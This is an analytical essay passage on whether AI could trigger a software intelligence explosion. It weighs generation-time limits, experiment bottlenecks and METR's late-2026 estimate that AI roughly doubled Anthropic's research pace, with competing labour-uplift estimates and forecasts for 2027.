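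Tadepalli lists earlier estimates, including one of 1.9 for language models by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. But in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill warn that the data and assumptions behind the whole debate are less reliable than most people realise.

### Why a wait rules out infinite growth

The threshold calculation treats improvement as continuous, as if every AI researcher became better as soon as someone had a good idea. In practice, a developer has to build the next system first, so each round of the loop takes some time, called the generation time.

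The continuous model predicts that capability reaches infinity at a finite date for any r above one. Ord shows that a minimum generation time rules this out because it limits the number of rounds. If every round takes at least a day, no more than 365 rounds can finish in a year. Each round adds a finite amount, however large, so the total after a year is finite. The same holds for any minimum above zero and any date.

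To reach infinity, the loop would have to complete infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the generation time would have to shrink towards zero quickly enough to keep the total finite. If the first round takes 100 days and each later round takes half as long as the one before, all the rounds together take 200 days. If each round instead takes 100 days divided by its number (100, 50, 33, 25, 20 and so on), the times also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit, so the loop never reaches infinity.

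Eth and Davidson suggest that training runs could approach zero length as long as each is somewhat faster than the last. That would not be enough for infinite growth, as the second series shows. Ord also doubts that the runs could keep shrinking.

The size of each improvement hardly matters to whether a self-improvement loop reaches infinity in finite time. A loop can do so even if it gains a little less every round, as long as the gains add up without limit and the rounds shorten fast enough. If the rounds shorten too slowly, it won't, even if its gains grow very quickly.

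The result is weaker than it sounds, because it rules out only growth to infinity in a finite time. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. A developer that makes its software four times as efficient every three months has a fixed generation time and no singularity, but its software is 256 times as efficient after a year. Ord also considers a measure of intelligence that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, then 30%, and so on. It would never reach infinity either, but it would rise about 310-fold in a year.

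He therefore expects an explosion to have several phases. Growth starts at the pace of human researchers, speeds up while AI shortens the rounds, settles into a fast exponential once the rounds can't get any shorter, and flattens as it nears some ceiling. Genewein and colleagues also expect obstacles to bend such growth into an S-shape long before it reaches infinity, but they say nobody knows when this would happen in AI research.

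### What sets the generation time

The self-improvement loops Ord describes take from seconds to decades. An AI agent can take seconds to rewrite its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Designing better pretraining, the first stage of training, takes months. Replacing the machines that print the finest patterns on chips would take decades. The fastest loops change only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. Ord thinks an agent that kept rewriting its own scaffold would soon run out of improvements unless somebody also changed the model inside it.

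*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes three feedback loops, only one of which is in software. The loops that run through hardware are slower, because even a finished chip design takes months to manufacture. The software loop needs no new chips, so a fast explosion would have to rely mainly on it.

The longest single wait in that loop is usually the training run. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he calls a rough research note, Davidson puts the largest runs at about three months and the gap between frontier models at one to two years. Releases have since come much closer together, as with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, but a new release may not involve a new run from scratch.

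A developer also has to find out whether the new system is a better researcher than the old one. Benchmarks with automatic scoring take hours. Open-ended research takes longer to judge. The agents in the shadow evaluations had six days for each question, so testing every new system that way would add about a week to every round, however quickly the developer trained the system.

#### Ways to shorten the wait

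Developers normally use gains in training efficiency to train more capable models, but they can use them to shorten training instead. With a method that is twice as efficient, a developer can train an equally capable model in half the time. Eth and Davidson describe a mixed case, in which a 30-fold gain in efficiency allows training runs that take a third of the time and are effectively ten times larger.

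Davidson's central guess is that, without retraining, software must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles, which corresponds to r = 1.25 in the simple model above. To double the pace of the whole loop, a developer must also halve the length of training runs, which takes a sixth doubling. Progress still accelerates, but about 20% more slowly. The slowdown is much greater when progress is very fast. For example, if one doubling were enough to double the pace, retraining would raise the number to two.

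This estimate assumes that developers shorten their runs gradually as AI takes over research. Davidson also modelled a sudden start, in which the runs are still long when AI takes over all the work, and software progress is already about ten times as fast as in early 2025. The table shows how many months his model takes to reach infinity, though in reality some other limit would come first.

| Software doublings before the pace doubles | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
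|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Even his most extreme case takes more than three months with retraining, which supports the argument against a takeoff within days or weeks. These times may be too short, because in the model new algorithms can speed up a run that is already under way. A developer that had to restart training for each improvement would wait longer. The table does not support the idea that retraining prevents an explosion.

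Developers can also get around the wait by improving a system after training, with better prompts, better tools or a short round of extra training. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which one such technique often improved performance in a particular domain as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would. The underlying model stays the same, though, so the gains may run out, as Ord expects for scaffolds. It is not known how much a developer can gain before that happens, and this determines whether the relevant wait is days or months.

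Overlapping the runs helps less, because it makes releases more frequent without shortening the loop. If each run takes three months and a new one starts every month, a new system comes out every month, but a run that starts in February cannot benefit from a system finished in March.

### Three outcomes from the same start

An invented example shows how much the wait for experiments matters. In each of three cases, the first round of improvement takes three months and makes the software four times as efficient, and r is 2, the top of Eth and Davidson's range for fixed hardware.

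In the first case nothing has to wait for experiments, so a round ends as soon as the researchers have done enough thinking for the next fourfold gain. At r = 2 each fourfold gain takes half as long as the last. In the second case every round takes three months, the length of the experiments and the training run, and brings another fourfold gain. In the third case each round needs runs with twice as much computation as the round before, on the same chips, so the wait doubles every time.

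| Gain in software efficiency | No waiting | Fixed wait of three months | Wait that doubles each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| 16-fold | 4.5 months | 6 months | 9 months |
| 64-fold | 5.3 months | 9 months | 21 months |
| 256-fold | 5.6 months | 12 months | 45 months |
| 1-million-fold | 6 months | 30 months | 256 years |

Without waiting, growth becomes infinite at six months. A fixed wait makes growth exponential, and a wait that doubles each round makes it roughly quadratic in elapsed time, which is too slow to be an explosion. The wait has to grow steeply to slow growth this much. If it grew by only 10% per round, the 256-fold gain would take 14 months, compared with 12 for a fixed wait.

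The last two columns also assume that each round of experiments yields a fourfold gain, however much the researchers think in the meantime. If all their thinking counts, as it does in the first case, efficiency at r = 2 is the square of total research effort. Four times as many researchers then do four times as much work in the second three months, and so on. Total effort goes from 1 unit to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 over four rounds, and efficiency after a year is 3.3 million times its starting level instead of 256. Even if the wait doubles each round, efficiency is up 168,000-fold after 21 months. Waiting for experiments therefore does little to slow progress unless the experiments also limit how much researchers can learn in each round.

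The argument from hypothesis chains is a reason to expect such a limit. If each round of experiments tests one hypothesis, and the next hypothesis depends on the result, extra thinking between results adds little. But an AI developer can pursue many independent chains at once, in data, training methods and the software around the model, and combine the improvements in the next system. With more separate chains, extra researchers can contribute more in each round, until research compute runs out.

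The argument rules out a fast takeoff only in the second case, where the wait stays long and each round yields a limited gain. It rules out an explosion altogether only in the third case, or if r is below the threshold. Its premises don't establish any of these conditions. Premise 4, that faster thought doesn't shorten a test, is true of a cell culture. But the length of a training run depends on how much computation the training method requires, which better thinking can reduce. So in AI research the wait can shrink, down to some minimum that nobody has measured.

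How long that minimum wait is matters far more than whether there is one. Suppose the wait starts at three months, halves every round until it reaches one week, and stays there. The loop then never reaches infinity, as Ord's result requires. But the million-fold gain would arrive after about seven months, compared with six months if there were no minimum and 30 months if the wait stayed at three months.

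## How much AI research has sped up by late 2026

Until November 2026, outsiders had to estimate the strength of the feedback loop from old data on software and from what AI developers chose to publish. On 5 November METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's staff had spent eleven weeks working with Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute figures, surveys and code output, and had interviewed about 15 key employees.

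They concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

### What METR measured

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, its models' scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in that year as in the two years before it, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

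Part of the acceleration is visible only inside Anthropic. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic earlier published an estimate of about 1.7, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of these models between July and October.

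METR lists reasons why the doubling may be an overestimate. The index concentrates on tasks with easily checked answers, where agents do best, and Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. But some growth rates had risen again shortly before the assessment ended, and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful the models became.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%" (quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*), while other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times its earlier level.

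Some researchers at rival companies were unconvinced. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, their complaints included a lack of rigour and that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing even faster than its capabilities. METR's finding addresses only part of the second complaint. It excludes faster growth in training compute, but a faster-growing supply of chips for experiments would also speed up research without any help from AI.

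Outsiders cannot settle this, because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR says that much of the removed evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that its own researchers disagreed about it.

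Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which is the part most relevant to the argument from experiments. METR says it saw no evidence that a shortage of ideas, training compute, compute for experiments or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident of this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Even if METR is right, the need for experiments may already be slowing progress, and without it the pace might have risen much more than twofold.

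### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers work with AI than without it. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full report. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) infers the uplift at Anthropic from the published finding in three steps.

The first step separates software from hardware. A model's capability depends on how much computation went into training it and how efficiently the software used that computation. Only the software part has sped up. If each part used to contribute half a unit of progress a year, software now has to contribute one and a half units, three times as much as before, for the total to reach two. If software used to contribute two thirds of the progress, it has to go 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, because the size of the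 speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

The second step is to work out the labour uplift from the speed of software progress. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas formula that gives researchers' thinking and experiments equal weight in improving software. If the supply of experiments grows no faster than before, the speed of software progress rises with the square root of the labour uplift. Progress 2 to 3 times as fast therefore requires a labour uplift of 4 to 9 times.

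This step depends heavily on the formula. The table shows the uplift needed under Cotra's assumption and two alternatives. The weight of one third is based on the estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing models.

| How thinking and experiments combine | Software 2 times as fast | 2.5 times | 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobb-Douglas, equal weights | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
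| Cobb-Douglas, thinking has a weight of one third | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| ρ = −0.4, equal weights | 5.2 | 11 | 22 |

The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so an uplift that doubled the pace at first no longer does a few months later. Cotra concludes that the uplift must now be higher than 4 to 9, "maybe" about 10, and says that substantially more or less is plausible.

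Suppose software used to become 2.5 times as efficient each year and now improves at 2.5 times that pace. It would gain an extra doubling over the old trend about every six months. If r, the returns to software research, is 1, each extra doubling doubles the research effort needed to keep up the new pace. If labour and experiments have equal weight and researchers run no extra experiments, that takes four times the labour, so the range of 4 to 9 would become 16 to 36 within half a year. If better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, as Davidson expects, twice the labour is enough and the range becomes 8 to 18. Cotra's figure of 10 therefore fits best if the acceleration is recent or if software gains also make more experiments possible.

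She describes a tenfold uplift as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day that passes outside, and could read, talk and write ten times as fast. She distinguishes this from having ten times as many employees, who would have to coordinate with each other. She thinks Anthropic probably couldn't have achieved this speed-up by hiring any number of people.

### What is in the gap between 10 and 2

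Under Cotra's assumptions, three effects explain why progress might only double when researchers work ten times as fast. With equal weights on research labor and experiments, a fixed supply of experiments reduces the tenfold speedup to about 3.2. Harder ideas reduce it to perhaps 2.5, and the unaccelerated growth of training compute reduces it to 2. These are reductions by factors of about 3.2, 1.3 and 1.25, so the fixed supply of experiments accounts for most of the gap.

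The other two factors have little to do with the argument from experiments. Ideas would get harder to find even if every experiment were free and instant. Training compute did not slow the researchers down, but it is a part of progress that AI has not sped up yet.

The factor for experiments also covers everything else that faster thinking leaves unchanged, including the months a large training run takes, the allocation of chips between teams, and decisions that wait for a manager. Cotra's formula counts research compute but has no separate term for test time, so a company short of chips and a company waiting for results would look the same in it.

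A more serious difficulty is that Cotra gets from 2 to 10 by assuming how much experiments slow research down, so the gap between the two numbers is not evidence for that assumption. Testing it requires a separate measurement of the labour uplift.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier. This is close to Cotra's figure of 10. But according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up the company in proportion.

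People also report larger gains in speed than in the value of their work. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found a median self-reported speed-up of 3 times, while the median change in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. If the answers at Anthropic were inflated to the same degree, their figure of 12 would fall to between 5.6 and 8.

### What eight times as much code implies

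Kwa (2026), an analysis by the METR researcher Thomas Kwa, starts from the amount of code merged, which is easier to count. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Other people at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusions.

If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, the Cobb-Douglas formula gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8. Kwa then tries different assumptions about how well extra code can replace a researcher's other work, and the uplift hardly changes.

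If code is nearly useless without more of the other work, researchers would have moved their time away from coding, and coding would have to be at least 23 times faster for them to produce eight times as much code. They would spend the time they saved on other work, for an uplift of about 2.75. If code instead replaces other work easily, researchers would now spend almost all their time coding. A speed-up of about fourfold would then be enough to produce eight times as much code, and the uplift would be about 3.1.

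The rise in code output also rules out the extreme case in which each unit of code requires a fixed amount of other work. In that case, researchers who split their time equally between coding and other work could at most double their code, however fast they wrote it. A researcher's tasks can therefore partly replace each other, but we can't infer from this how well thinking can replace research compute, which is the elasticity that matters for an intelligence explosion.

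The weakest part of this estimate is the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In an earlier METR trial, ten programmers wrote about 1.8 times as much code for a task when they could use AI. Correcting for that would reduce the uplift to about 2. People also use AI to write code that they would never have bothered to write by hand, and Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", according to The Decoder. However, if AI makes other work even 1.3 times as fast, the uplift rises from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5.

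That is a quarter of Cotra's figure. The two estimates are not quite comparable, because Kwa counts only coding agents and his data end in June, before Anthropic trained the models that impressed its staff in October. But the difference greatly affects how strong the brake appears to be. The table shows how much weight thinking must have in the Cobb-Douglas formula if software progress is now 2.5 times as fast and faster researchers caused all of the speedup. It ignores the effect of ideas getting harder to find.

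| Labour uplift | Basis | Weight of thinking | Gain in software progress from twice the thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Kwa's estimate | 1.0 | 100% |
| 6 | Staff polls, discounted by half | 0.51 | 43% |
| 10 | Cotra's estimate | 0.40 | 32% |
| 12 | Staff polls | 0.37 | 29% |

For a given speedup in software progress, a smaller uplift to researchers implies that experiments hold research back less. If researchers work 2.5 times as fast and software progress is also 2.5 times as fast, experiments are not holding research back at all. So anyone who accepts METR's estimate that the pace of progress has doubled, but thinks Anthropic's employees exaggerate their uplift, has to conclude that experiments matter less. The best evidence that experiments slow research a lot would be a large uplift combined with a doubled pace.

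A sceptic could instead doubt that progress has doubled in speed. Kwa cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies AI timelines, that gives labour a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45. With those weights, a labour uplift of 2.83 speeds up research by a factor of 1.77. If that applies only to software, overall capability would improve 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast as before, which is still within METR's range. The sceptic could then hold that the uplift and the speed-up are both modest, and that compute limits research about as much as Greenblatt assumes.

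### The case that the loop is too weak

None of this shows that the loop can sustain itself. Naam, who had argued that designing minds may get harder faster than minds get smarter, made the strongest recent case that it can't. In a guest essay on the blog Noahpinion on 27 September 2026, he estimated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away.

In a self-sustaining feedback loop, each 10% improvement in AI leads to at least another 10%. In a loop a tenth to a fifth as strong, the first 10% leads to only another 1 to 2%, and each later gain is smaller still, for a total of 11 to 12.5%. At that strength, AI speeds up its own development, but most of the progress still has to come from people and new chips.

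Naam's calibration in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* follows gains from AI activity to useful research to better AI, with diminishing returns along the way. For the first stage, Naam reports that OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens per researcher as before but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. If that relationship holds, the number of experiments grows roughly as the 0.1 power of the number of tokens, so doubling the experiments would take more than a thousand times as many tokens. Proportional returns would require a power of 1, about ten times the exponent for this stage alone.

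The comparison is weaker evidence against the loop than it looks. Tokens measure how much thinking a company pays for, and it may well use them for low-value work once they are cheap. The number of experiments also doesn't reflect any improvement in researchers' choice of experiments. But the figure is good evidence that the need for experiments slows the loop, since OpenAI's agents could not create the chips that more experiments would have needed. They could only use the existing chips better, for example by making each experiment smaller.

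Naam also relies on OpenAI's records of how often its agents finish tasks unaided. Through July, the agents reached an 80% success rate only on tasks that take a person about 15 minutes, whereas benchmarks suggest they could do so on tasks of around four hours. METR agrees that AI at Anthropic mostly assists researchers and seldom works alone. But an AI assistant can double the pace of research, so this evidence is more relevant to when full automation will arrive than to how much AI helps now.

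The Noahpinion essay, published more than five weeks before METR's assessment, argues partly from the absence of any sign that AI progress was accelerating. That argument no longer holds for Anthropic, where the index scores now show an acceleration, at least once the unreleased models are included. The essay's other arguments still stand, because a pace that has doubled once may need ever more labour uplift just to be maintained. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also find that progress has accelerated, but at a rising price per unit, and they conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

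Figures from Cunningham and colleagues put the loop much closer to sustaining itself, at about 60% of the required strength (a 9% gain per index point, where 15% would be enough), compared with Naam's 10 to 20%. Their estimate uses engineers' reports of their own speed, which probably overstate the speedup, while Naam's uses the number of experiments, which probably understates it.

Anthropic's figures are also hard to reconcile with the most optimistic models of an explosion. Naam points out that Chan and colleagues assume that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. On that assumption, the 12-fold uplift that employees report would make software progress about 30 times as fast. METR saw nothing like this, so either the employees greatly overestimate their uplift or the returns to labour are far lower than the model assumes.

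### What the two readings predict for 2027

Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound, and writes in her essay's subtitle that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superintelligent AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below a half, which is lower than the estimate of the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Naam thinks AI will keep improving very fast by the standards of other technologies, but without an explosion, because each gain in AI produces too little further progress.

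Under the compounding forecast, progress doubles again, to four times the old pace. Software would then have to improve 5.5 to 7 times as fast as it used to, compared with 2.5 to 3 times now. With equal weights, the labour uplift would have to rise from about 10 to roughly 50, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. The uplift reported in Anthropic's polls doubled within a few months, so such a rise is conceivable, although nobody knows how much of the reported gain was real.

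Growth in compute helps sustain the earlier pace of progress but does not explain a further doubling, because the old trend already included growing compute. Kwa estimates that tripling a developer's compute each year, about the current rate, raises effective research input by about 1.6-fold a year with no contribution from AI.

The table shows how much progress Anthropic would make in 2027 if it starts the year at twice the old pace and the pace then changes steadily. The unit is one year of progress at the old pace.

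| Pace during 2027 | Progress by the end of June | Progress by the end of December |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles again, to 4 times the old rate | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| Stays at twice the old rate | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Falls back to the old rate | 0.85 | 1.4 |

The forecasts differ by about 20% by the end of June, which is too little for benchmarks to detect reliably. Even after a year of data, METR's confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. Benchmark scores alone probably won't show which course AI research is on before late 2027. If Cotra's extrapolation is right, the acceleration would be far advanced by then.

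Comparing research inputs with software progress could give an earlier answer. If agents do several times as much useful work but software improves no faster, then experiments or some other scarce input are holding research back. If both rise together, such limits are weak. The developers have the monthly figures on research compute, agent output and software efficiency needed for this comparison, but Anthropic redacted much of the corresponding evidence in METR's report.
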